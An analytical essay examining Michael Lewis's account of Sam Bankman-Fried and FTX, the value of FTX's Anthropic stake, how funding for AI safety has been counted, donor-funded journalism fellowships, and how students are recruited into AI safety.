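The people who talk most in *Going Infinite* also seem the most foolish. Heicklen thinks this is largely because of who agreed to be interviewed. Cautious people decline interviews with a famous writer, especially about a company that has just collapsed, so they hardly appear in the book. She counts 90 mentions of Singh and only 14 of Gabe Bankman-Fried, the founder's brother, who ran the group that distributed much of the political money. In his only quotation, Gabe says he had treated Sam as another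 tenant in the family house.

Lewis spends more than a chapter on Natalie Tien, who became FTX's head of public relations without any experience of the work. The finance writer Patrick McKenzie pointed out that M Group, a communications consultancy, deserved much of the credit for Bankman-Fried's good press but got only one paragraph. Wang comes across in the book as almost never speaking, but he testified fluently for the prosecution at the trial, so his silence around Lewis now looks prudent.

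Access also made Lewis too easy on his main source. Bankman-Fried stated many of his beliefs as probabilities, which made them sound careful and made it hard to call them false. When about $4 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ripple went missing in Alameda's early days, he said there was an 80% chance it would turn up. Lewis does not ask where the 80% came from. Heicklen would have liked Lewis to write down such predictions and check how often they came true, which would have judged Bankman-Fried by his own standard.

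Her best example is a bet from his internship at Jane Street. Interns could gamble with each other but could lose no more than $100 a day. Bankman-Fried bet another intern on the size of the biggest loss any intern would have that day, and would win the amount by which it exceeded $65. He then paid other interns $1 each to flip a coin with him for nearly $100. Lewis writes that he did this four times, with a mathematician's indifference to his colleagues' feelings. But the first flip had already pushed the biggest loss to about $100, so more flips couldn't increase his winnings from the bet. Each later flip was an even gamble that cost him a dollar to arrange. Matt Levine, a finance columnist, noticed the problem first. The sums are tiny, but the error matters because Lewis uses the story to show a man who always follows the expected value, when after the first flip he was wasting money to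 humiliate somebody.

Heicklen also objects to Lewis's account of Alameda's first investors. Lewis repeats Singh's complaint that these effective altruists charged 50% interest, like loan sharks. She replies that investors in a typical hedge fund keep about 80% of the profits, so lenders who took 50% were being generous. She concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a borrower owes interest even in a bad year.

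Lewis's figures for 2018 suggest that the deal was closer to profit-sharing. Alameda made $30 million that year on $40 million in trading capital, and the investors took half, or $15 million. Interest at 50% on $40 million would have been $20 million. The rate could still have been 50% if some of the capital was interest-free or stayed for only part of the year. Lewis doesn't give the terms, so his comparison of the investors with Russian oligarchs relies on the account of a young engineer with no background in finance.

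### Were the motives sincere?

Lewis believes that Bankman-Fried and his three colleagues wanted money so they could give it away. The book's title comes from the preface, where Lewis explains that Bankman-Fried needed "infinity dollars" to tackle the biggest threats to life on earth, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI that turned on humanity.

The strongest evidence that Bankman-Fried was sincere dates from before he was famous. After paying investors, staff, expenses and taxes for 2018, Alameda gave $1.5 million to effective altruist causes. That was only 5% of what it had made from trading, but the firm was short of capital, was borrowing at very high interest rates, and had just lost half its staff. Someone who only wanted to look generous could have waited. Lewis also quotes what Bankman-Fried wrote after the staff left, that he had damaged the movement and that his net impact had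 probably been negative so far. An impostor probably wouldn't have written this, although Bankman-Fried may have expected colleagues to read it.

Even then, there was some evidence that Bankman-Fried's altruism was insincere. Managers who left Alameda told its investors that he was faking it, though an insider told Lewis they said this because it was the meanest thing they could think of. After the collapse, Bankman-Fried wrote to Kelsey Piper of Vox that much of his public talk about ethics had been a game played for reputation. Lewis later called that exchange an aberration. A better reading is that Bankman-Fried despised ordinary moral rules but still believed in maximising good outcomes. This fits Ellison's testimony that he thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in utilitarian thinking.

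Lewis is probably right that Bankman-Fried's altruism was sincere, but that excuses less than the tone of his book suggests. Fraud requires an intention to deceive people out of their money, and a person can have that intention while planning to spend all of it on vaccines. At the sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried had known his conduct was criminal and regretted making a bad bet on the chance of being caught. If he was sincere, the case is also harder for effective altruists. They could disown a con man who had only borrowed their vocabulary, but if he believed their arguments, there is a question of whether those arguments helped lead him to steal.

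### "Without bloodshed"

Lewis writes that a historian will one day marvel at how effective altruism turned its back on living people "without bloodshed or even, really, much shouting". He says almost nobody rebelled when the movement shifted its focus from poor children in Africa to future children in another galaxy. He concludes that the maths had always guided people in the movement much more than ordinary feeling.

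The first part is wrong about the money, as Open Philanthropy's and GiveWell's spending shows. Lewis was watching a fund that Bankman-Fried had set up for longtermist projects, and he mistook its priorities for the whole movement's.

Lewis is closer to the truth in reporting little open conflict over the movement's change in priorities. There was more than he reports, including the public doubts of Kaufman, Hurford and Karnofsky and the hostility that Cremer and Kemp describe, but the movement never split. The most likely reason is that new billionaires brought new money, since charities usually fight when one cause takes another's budget. The relative quiet is therefore weak evidence of how strongly people felt about the change.

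One forum reader also objected to the idea that calculation shows a lack of feeling. The reader imagined two people who each have $50,000 and want to help the blind. The first pays for a guide dog and enjoys meeting its new owner. The second pays to prevent blindness in a poor country and saves the sight of perhaps 1,000 people, which the reader thought showed greater empathy. Another forum user calculated that preventing one case of blindness costs around $3,000, because a pair of vitamin A pills costs about $2.70 and only about one in 1,100 children who get them would otherwise have gone blind. On that estimate, the second donor saves the sight of about 16 people. The first figure was about 60 times too high, but the argument still holds because the second donor helps more people than the first.

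### Where the money went

Lewis had been asking since FTX's collapse where all the money had gone. Near the end of the book he answers, "nowhere. It was still there." By the middle of 2023 John Ray, the executive who took over the company in bankruptcy, had gathered about $7 billion in cash and assets he could sell quickly. In a television interview just before publication, Lewis said that FTX had been a great real business and would still be making money if nobody had started a run on it.

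A run can ruin an honest bank because the bank can't call in every loan in a week. But an exchange that keeps its customers' assets, as FTX was supposed to, can pay everyone on the same afternoon. The run on FTX revealed that the money was already missing. Ray later found tokens, company shares and other property, much of it bought with customers' deposits, and a good deal of it rose in price while the customers waited.

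FTX (2026) announced its fifth payout to creditors, about $900 million, for 31 July 2026, more than three and a half years after the bankruptcy filing. The estate expects to pay most customers more than their claims, which has let Bankman-Fried say that nobody lost anything. He told The Economist in October that he had paid his debts, in an interview that also ran as Hindustan Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts* (2026). The administrators paid them, after a court had taken control of the company from him.

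The claims are also smaller than they sound. The bankruptcy court fixed each one at the dollar value of the customer's holdings when FTX filed in November 2022, close to the bottom of the market, and priced a bitcoin at about $16,900. Under the plan announced in May 2024, most customers were to get about 118% of their claims, so someone who had kept one bitcoin on the exchange would receive about $20,000. When Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024, a bitcoin cost around $70,000. A customer who had held only dollars came out ahead in cash terms, but one who had held a bitcoin could buy back less than a third of it. Sumability's *Bankman-Fried Expresses Remorse But Disputes Legality of Actions in First Prison Interview* reported that customers were still owed more than $19 billion at the crypto prices of the time.

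Even full repayment in bitcoin would not have undone the crime. A person commits fraud when they take money by deception, and what happens to the money afterwards affects only the size of the loss. Suppose a custodian secretly takes $100 from a customer and bets it at even odds. If the bet wins, the custodian returns the $100 and keeps the $100 in winnings, but if it loses, the customer has nothing. The customer bears all the risk without agreeing to it, and can at best break even. Kaplan made the same point by comparing Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, wins, and asks for a lighter sentence. Sumability also reports that Kaplan called the claim that FTX could have repaid everyone "logically flawed" and "speculative".

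Kaplan found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors in FTX $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. These losses total almost exactly the $11.02 billion that he ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit, and an appeals court has upheld the order. The forfeiture is separate from the bankruptcy payouts (EconoTimes, *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts*, 2026). On 10 September 2026, Bankman-Fried petitioned the Supreme Court to review whether prosecutors should have been allowed to show the jury evidence of customers' losses. He still says he is innocent, as Li reported in June 2026 in *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*.

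Lewis finished the book too early to use the trial, which supplied the best evidence against his picture of a real business with sloppy accounts. Witnesses described deliberate deception. Ellison testified that in 2022 she drew up seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet for a worried lender, and that Bankman-Fried chose one that hid what the firm had borrowed from FTX's customers. Wang said that FTX had advertised an insurance fund whose published size came partly from a random number generator.

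### The Anthropic shares

Lewis lists $500 million of shares in Anthropic, then a little-known start-up, among Bankman-Fried's purchases. The shares are now the best argument that the money was still there, and reporters covering Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 gave very different estimates of what they would be worth.

Bankman-Fried bought 13.5% of Anthropic in late 2021, according to the Fortune article *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The purchase valued Anthropic at about $3.7 billion. Anthropic then sold new shares to other investors, which diluted FTX's stake to 7.84% by 2024. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake that year for about $1.34 billion, which was $840 million more than FTX had paid and implied a value of about $17 billion for Anthropic.

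The Fortune article contains two errors. It reports that Jane Street alone spent the $1.34 billion, but that was the estate's total from every buyer. By Grigera Naón's own account, the buyers also included the Ford Foundation and an investment vehicle linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. The article also values the shares at "over $35 million", which would have been a 97% loss, though its headline correctly uses billions. The $35 billion should therefore be read as the value of everything the estate sold, of which Jane Street owns a part.

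EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gave a figure more than three times as high. It multiplied 7.84% by a possible company value of $1.5 trillion, and acknowledged that this left out any dilution after 2024. Anthropic has raised a great deal of money since then, so the true figure must be well below $117.6 billion.

A rough calculation for November 2026 requires assumptions about the number of shares and how far the FTX stake has shrunk. Anthropic's proposed top price of $78 would have valued the company at roughly $1.4 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. If reporters calculated the $35 billion at that price, the stake had fallen to 2.5%. If the stake shrank after 2024 by the same proportion as it had between 2021 and 2024, it would be 4.55%.

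The shares sold to the public at $83 and closed their first day at $97.17, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported. They fell to $73.85 the following week and recovered to $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

| Share price | Value of Anthropic | Stake of 2.5% | Stake of 4.55% | Stake of 7.84% (no dilution) |
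|---|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low in late November) | $1.33 trillion | $33 billion | $60 billion | $104 billion |
| $83 (offer price) | $1.49 trillion | $37 billion | $68 billion | $117 billion |
| $97.17 (close, 19 November) | $1.74 trillion | $44 billion | $79 billion | $137 billion |
| $106.45 (close, 30 November) | $1.91 trillion | $48 billion | $87 billion | $150 billion |

The 2.5% column is the most believable because it starts from a published value for these particular shares. In that column, the stake is worth $33 billion to $48 billion, depending on the day. Neither press report shows how many shares the estate sold or whether Anthropic has since split its stock. Those two facts would make both assumptions unnecessary.

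Bankman-Fried has complained to the New York Times about the sale of FTX's Anthropic shares. With hindsight, the sale gave up an enormous gain, since the buyers have made about 25 times their money even at the lower prices. But the administrators' job was to repay customers, and they got close to what private investors were then paying for Anthropic. The shares could not have saved FTX in 2022, because customers wanted $8 billion within days and a stake in a private company takes months to sell. Even at the 2024 price, the stake would have covered only a sixth of the shortfall.

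### Faux and Morris

Zeke Faux's *Number Go Up* came out three weeks before *Going Infinite*. Faux, an investigative reporter at Bloomberg, had also visited Bankman-Fried in the Bahamas in early 2022 and written a largely friendly profile, and he admits in the book that he missed the fraud. But Bankman-Fried is only one of his subjects. Faux set out to learn whether Tether, the company behind a digital coin pegged to the dollar, really had the dollars to back it, and his reporting took him to Cambodia, where criminal gangs held workers captive and forced them to cheat strangers out of cryptocurrency. Because he spent so much time with people crypto had hurt, he was less easily charmed by the people it had made rich. He writes much less than Lewis about how Alameda recruited or what the Future Fund's staff were like, so *Going Infinite* is still the better source on the movement.

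David Z. Morris, a former CoinDesk journalist, called the collapse of FTX a crime within weeks of the bankruptcy. His *Stealing the Future* (2025) argues that Bankman-Fried's beliefs partly explain the fraud. In his account, utilitarian arithmetic and visions of a vast technological future led Bankman-Fried to see other people's deposits as money he could put to better use. Ellison's testimony gives this some support. But thousands of people held the same beliefs and stole nothing, and the executives who tried to remove Bankman-Fried in 2018 were also effective altruists. The ideas may have helped him justify the theft to himself, but they can't explain why he committed it when colleagues who shared them left.

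## Who paid for AI safety, and for some of the reporting

Donation records show that effective altruism's donors paid for much of the later growth of AI safety. Records from the early years contradict the frequent claim by the movement's critics that its money created the field. The amount these donors gave is harder to determine because the published totals mix grants with investments, promises and personal fortunes.

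### The first donors

Yudkowsky's institute opened in 2000 and at first aimed to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people. It turned to the dangers of such AI in 2005, six years before effective altruism had a name. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that a small group of private donors supported the field in its early days, and that the investor Peter Thiel was the institute's lead donor.

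Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that global spending on AI safety in 2017 was about $9 million, less than Musk's single gift. Calling his gift effective altruist money would be an exaggeration. MIT Technology Review listed Musk among the billionaires fighting longtermist risks, but also reported MacAskill's concern that people were confusing his philosophy with Musk's worldview.

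Open Philanthropy greatly increased funding for AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimated that by 2019 effective altruists alone were spending about $40 million a year on it, and Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's cumulative grants at $330 million by 2023. The money paid for young researchers' training, conferences, fellowships and new organisations, and helped keep Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes going. Campos and Schiff think it is difficult to overstate how much this mattered, which seems right for 2016 to 2021, when Open Philanthropy was the field's main grantmaker. But in April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, more than twice what Open Philanthropy granted for AI safety that year.

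### What the totals count

The largest figures, such as the $46 billion supposedly "committed" by 2021, mostly measure donors' wealth, which is a poor guide to grants. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, an analysis from the time of FTX's collapse, similarly reached nearly $50 billion for mid-2022, starting from a Forbes estimate that Bankman-Fried was worth $24 billion. Such estimates were uncertain, and Moskovitz remarked that Forbes put his wealth at about half of Bloomberg's figure. The same analysis found little correlation between his wealth and how much Open Philanthropy gave away each year.

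MIT Technology Review's figure of $260 million is much more useful because it covers only the money Open Philanthropy had directed to AI risk since its founding.

The Future Fund is usually credited with more than $160 million in grants in under nine months. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* gives $160 million as the FTX Foundation's total by September 2022, and guesses that 50% to 80% of it went to longtermist causes of all kinds. The Future Fund's database listed much less for AI safety, about $32 million between February and August, including $5 million for Ought, which was building a research tool, and $1.5 million for a researcher at Cornell. By Crary's count, the fund committed slightly more than that to the effective altruism movement itself, including $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

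The most misleading total appeared in December 2022, in the summary under the headline of The New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I.*, which said that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had "spent" more than $530 million to fight the dangers of AI. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter item about the article, breaks the sum down into $500 million for Anthropic and $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety, and describes the money as "given or promised". About 94% of the total therefore bought shares in Anthropic, and some of the rest may never have been paid out.

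Another widely used figure comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt essay on the movement's alleged bait-and-switch. She first counted half a billion dollars behind work on AI as an existential risk, and a second summary of public data came to $883 million. In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she raised these totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion by adding a $665 million cryptocurrency gift that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. The gift makes up more than half of the $1.1 billion, and receiving it is not the same as spending it on AI safety.

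David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, cited Weiss-Blatt's research in November 2025 when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that he was alleging a $1 billion plot. Open Philanthropy told her that it supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also saw enormous potential in the technology.

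| Total | Where it appeared | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $46 billion | MIT Technology Review | Mostly personal fortunes, for all causes |
| Nearly $50 billion | *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* | Donors' estimated wealth in mid-2022 |
| $260 million | MIT Technology Review | Open Philanthropy's money for AI risk up to October 2022 |
| $160 million | *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* | The FTX Foundation's giving to all causes up to September 2022 |
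| $530 million | The New York Times | $500 million of Anthropic shares and $30 million earmarked for grants |
| $500 million or $883 million | Weiss-Blatt | Public data on funding for AI existential risk |
| $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion | Weiss-Blatt | The same, plus one $665 million gift |

### How much came from FTX

Hao's figures put the movement's AI safety funding at over $100 million in 2022. If FTX's Future Fund paid all $32 million of the AI safety grants in its database, its share was roughly 32% at most. The share was probably lower, because FTX collapsed before some recipients got their money. Counting only grants made by June, about $20 million, it was around 20%. FTX was a large new donor, but most of the money came from elsewhere.

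Counting FTX's $500 million purchase of Anthropic shares as a grant would raise its portion of AI safety funding from 32% ($32 million of $100 million) to 89% ($532 million of $600 million). FTX would then look like almost the only funder of AI safety, although it had not given away any more money. This is a serious error because a buyer of shares still owns something afterwards, and FTX's creditors eventually got far more for these shares than FTX had paid.

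Treating planned donations as money already given can be nearly as misleading. In October 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that Bankman-Fried planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year. His foundation had given out $160 million by September, about a sixth of that maximum.

### After the collapse

Fortune (2022) warned in the week of FTX's bankruptcy that the collapse could threaten important research on the dangers of AI. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* later estimated that longtermist causes had lost potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year in expected funding. Most of this was future grants that organisations had planned around but never received.

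The immediate damage was smaller. Two of the movement's small-grant funds reported shortfalls of about $450,000 and $550,000 a month. People at organisations that had taken FTX money feared having to return it. Nover's *Hard Numbers* reported during Bankman-Fried's trial that the bankruptcy estate did try to recover donations, with $6.5 million at stake in one case.

AI safety grants fell by roughly a fifth in 2023, to about $80 million from Hao's total of over $100 million the year before. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, gave about $30 million, and the movement's Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4 million. The totals for the two years come from different counts, so the comparison is approximate.

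Since then funding has grown faster than it did in Bankman-Fried's time. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Grantees may receive this money over several years. Even so, by 2025 Coefficient Giving alone was committing more than ten times what the Future Fund had given to AI safety.

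Published figures and estimates put total funding from the main funders at around $500 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. Open Philanthropy's share is about 70% of the 2025 total and a little over half of the 2026 total. Both totals include some money twice because funders give to each other. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may be the third-largest funder in 2026. It expects to spend about $250 million, so a growing part of the field's money comes from the industry it studies.

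Individual organisations also have a wider mix of backers than before. The research group FAR.AI announced more than $30 million of commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation financed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife. Open Philanthropy itself has become less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that the organisation more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million.

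Critics still inflate AI safety's budget by using totals for the whole effective altruism movement. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* says that six grantmakers aligned with the movement deployed $1.25 billion in 2025. Open Philanthropy alone gave about $1 billion that year across all its causes, including global health and animal welfare. The $1.25 billion total is believable for the movement, but it is more than twice what AI safety received.

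### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away far more than the AI safety field has ever spent. According to *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that each had pledged 80% of their personal wealth. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes the pledge as 80% of their Anthropic equity, worth $112 billion at the November flotation price. That implies total holdings of $140 billion, or an average of $20 billion per founder.

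The value changes with the share price and ranged from about $100 billion to $144 billion in late November. Open Philanthropy, by comparison, has directed a little over $8 billion to all causes since 2014. If the founders gave a tenth of the $112 billion to AI safety over ten years, they would add about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Open Philanthropy expects to commit in 2026.

It is too early to count any of this as AI safety funding. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and a fall in the price before then would leave them less to donate. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, said that having charitable money does not make it easy to spend well.

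It is also uncertain which causes will receive the money. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one of the founders would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government-backed savings programme for children. The programme is unrelated to AI safety, and few effective altruists would consider it a top priority. Peter Singer hopes for large gifts to fight extreme poverty, and animal charities are preparing for more donations.

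Anthropic's staff have made their own pledges, worth billions of dollars by Amodei's account, and the company matches employees' gifts of shares. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that, before the flotation, the company showed prospective investors a non-cash expense connected with this giving. Shareholders therefore bear part of the cost. Stock, who doubts that philanthropy will do the donors much moral good, mentions a former employee whose interviewer asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. Unsure whether the job depended on his answer, he said yes, but he resigned before he received any shares. His account is a reason to ask how freely staff made their pledges, though one applicant's memory does not establish a company policy.

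Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson for him and Tuna told the New York Times that they moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Pirate Wires (2026) estimated in August that pledged shares in OpenAI and Anthropic could yield well over $100 billion if both companies went public above their latest valuations. The Anthropic founders' pledge alone is now worth roughly that much on paper.

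### Donors' money in newsrooms

Bankman-Fried also gave money to journalism. Fortune (2022) reported that his family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, gave a $5 million grant to ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom. He had also invested in Semafor and funded Vox's Future Perfect. A New York Times report in the NZ Herald described a network of FTX-funded political committees, nonprofits and consultants whose aims included making Bankman-Fried the authoritative voice on crypto. He therefore had reasons unrelated to AI to want good relations with the press.

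Vox and Semafor disclosed their financial ties to Sam Bankman-Fried. They also published some of the most damaging material about him, including Semafor's investigation and his messages to Kelsey Piper of Vox. Both appeared after FTX failed, when he had no more money to give, so they are weak evidence of how freely either outlet would have written about him while he was funding it. Matthews's essay shows that a reporter who took the money could still warn readers about depending on it, but not which questions he might have asked without the grant.

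### The Tarbell fellowships

The longest-running dispute concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Since 2022 it has placed early-career reporters in newsrooms and paid them stipends of up to $50,000 for nine months. Its fellows have worked at outlets including Time, Bloomberg, the Guardian, the Verge and the Los Angeles Times. Open Philanthropy is its largest donor. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists funding from the Future of Life Institute, Tallinn's fund, the movement's infrastructure fund, and some family foundations that do not specialise in AI.

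In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which then quietly added a disclosure to the article, according to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. OpenAI objected to the reporter's funding, and Tani reports no complaint about the facts. The complaint was still justified, because readers of a story about the Future of Life Institute needed to know that it had helped to pay the writer. NBC should have told them from the start.

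The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes the fullest case against the Tarbell fellowship. It mentions NBC's disclosure but not that NBC added it only after OpenAI complained. Its main evidence is a review of articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows, which found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The article gives no counts. It also doesn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, so the review can't separate the donors' influence from what any AI reporter would have written in 2025.

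The topics don't fit the accusation very well either. They include chatbots that might encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres. These are mostly present-day harms that AI ethics researchers study, and some of those researchers, such as Timnit Gebru, are among the movement's harshest critics. The Washington Examiner also acknowledges that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives editors a commercial reason to run such stories whoever pays the reporter.

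It adds that The Argument, a centre-left outlet, received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 and later published several pieces critical of AI. The grant was for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth. A funder might still hope for sympathetic coverage of other subjects, but a few headlines are not enough evidence that Open Philanthropy received it.

The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* goes much further and says Tarbell's fellowship programme helps to explain why so much of the press covers AI "like a horror film". Tarbell had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Even if they all wrote only alarming stories, they could hardly account for the tone of the whole American press.

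Tarbell answers that it has a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work and never directs assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows, but would not say so on the record. An executive at another partner outlet accused OpenAI of "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Tani's own employer, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow but published none of their work. Tani thought editors should be more careful about accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

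Naina Bajekal, Open Philanthropy's communications director, replied that the organization has no part in coverage decisions. She wrote Time's 2022 cover story on effective altruism and later became the magazine's executive editor. Time has had four Tarbell fellows. Her later job at Open Philanthropy shows how close the funders and the people covering them can be, but it is not evidence that she slanted the 2022 article.

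AI companies pay for journalism as well. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft funded a $10 million programme for local newspapers through the Lenfest Institute. OpenAI has also given more than $5 million through the American Journalism Project. Tarbell's 16 fellows in 2025 would have received $800,000 in total if each had been paid the full $50,000. The Lenfest money pays for engineers and software, while Tarbell pays people to write about AI, so Tarbell can influence coverage more directly, though with less money.

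No published evidence shows that these payments changed what any newsroom said about AI. A fair test would compare fellows with colleagues on the same desk, or an outlet's coverage before and after a fellow arrived. It is more plausible that the payments increased the amount of coverage. NBC took on its fellow about a month before announcing major layoffs, so the donors were probably paying for reporting that NBC would not have funded itself.

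As evidence of a wider effect, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for the gap to show what American donors achieved. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, also told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the extinction risks that these donors emphasise.

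Donors can also influence which experts a reporter talks to, which is much harder for readers to see because newspapers rarely explain who introduced them to the experts they quote. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — AI Safety Communications Centre* lists a $288,000 grant that Open Philanthropy made in August 2023 to a project that puts journalists in touch with AI safety experts.

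## Recruits, group houses and reports of abuse

Donors also paid to recruit people into AI safety. A team of 11 at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly to get more people working to prevent AI catastrophes, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), a forum post by a team member. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists the usual ways into the field, including career advice, conferences, university groups, shared offices and podcasts. Typically a student joins a reading group, goes to a retreat or a programming bootcamp, wins a paid fellowship and then takes a job at a nonprofit or an AI company. Some fellowships lead to government jobs instead.

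### One student's route through Stanford

Nitasha Tiku reported on campus recruits to AI safety in a July 2023 Washington Post feature, also published in the Anchorage Daily News. Her main example was Gabriel Mukobi, who first heard that AI could wipe out humanity while on a gap year during the pandemic. He found it hard to believe, but he joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 rapid progress in AI had made the warnings look prescient.

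That summer Mukobi announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment, in a blog post with a drawing of a tree. The soil represented a broad group of students, the roots represented the most promising of them, and the trunk represented the pipeline that would carry them upwards. Because some people thought the field disreputable, he planned to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". In September he emailed student mailing lists about a student-led seminar for course credit, and offered free bubble tea at the introductory session. By mid-2023, 100 students had finished the group's discussion courses, and Mukobi had graduated and was about to start a master's in computer science.

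Open Philanthropy's new fellowship paid undergraduate leaders of student clubs up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for the group's expenses, a maximum of $194,500. Tiku doesn't say whether Mukobi received the fellowship. Open Philanthropy had also given more than $1.5 million to two Stanford academics to start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which sponsored a student group and an annual conference.

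Some of the larger numbers in the feature are doubtful. Tiku wrote that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a "pipeline of talent" to fight rogue AI. Campos and Schiff put all the funder's AI safety grants by 2023 at only $330 million, so her figure probably included grants for building up effective altruism in general. She also wrote that the funder had supported dozens of AI safety clubs around the country in the past year, but later counted groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe combined. The headline, which described elite schools as "fixated on the AI apocalypse", went well beyond her evidence, since a hundred students is less than 1% of Stanford.

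But Tiku understated Stanford's importance by not mentioning MATS, which students there had started. MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, and it became one of the field's main training programmes. It was originally called SERI MATS, after the initiative that Open Philanthropy had funded.

In the forum thread *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, an Open Philanthropy employee thanked Tiku for giving the funder a chance to respond before publication and said it was very excited by the groups' work.

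### What recruits said had influenced them

The best data on how people entered the field come from a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy. The organization asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. They answered in their own words, and its staff then sorted the answers.

| Influence | Share naming it | Number |
|---|---|---|
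| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| Ord's writing | 4% | 12 |

This supports Tiku's emphasis on campuses, although three quarters of the respondents did not mention a university group. Of all respondents, 60% named something the survey team had funded. The team wanted to evaluate its own grants and chose whom to ask, so the respondents are not a random sample of the field.

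The survey also can't show how well the groups recruit, because it left out students who joined one but didn't go into the field. The 82 people would be one in five members if their groups had 410 members in total, but one in a hundred if they had 8,200.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* adds eight career histories, summarised by Anthropic's model Claude. In one, a student received Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He took degrees in cognitive science and machine learning, won a grant from the movement's Long-Term Future Fund, paused his doctorate to do MATS, and founded Apollo, which tests AI models for deception. In another, a Harvard freshman received a copy of Ord's *The Precipice*. He joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about extinction, then went on to a long workshop in California, a bootcamp, an internship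 and a job at OpenAI. A third person went to the Bay Area for three days and stayed for six weeks. The books may therefore matter more than the table suggests, because people who got them from a university group could have credited the group instead.

The author picked these eight as people doing valuable work, so their histories show that the route exists but not how often it succeeds. Two of the eight were already worried about very powerful AI before they met anyone in the movement. A campus group may have given such people colleagues and a job without changing their minds about the danger.

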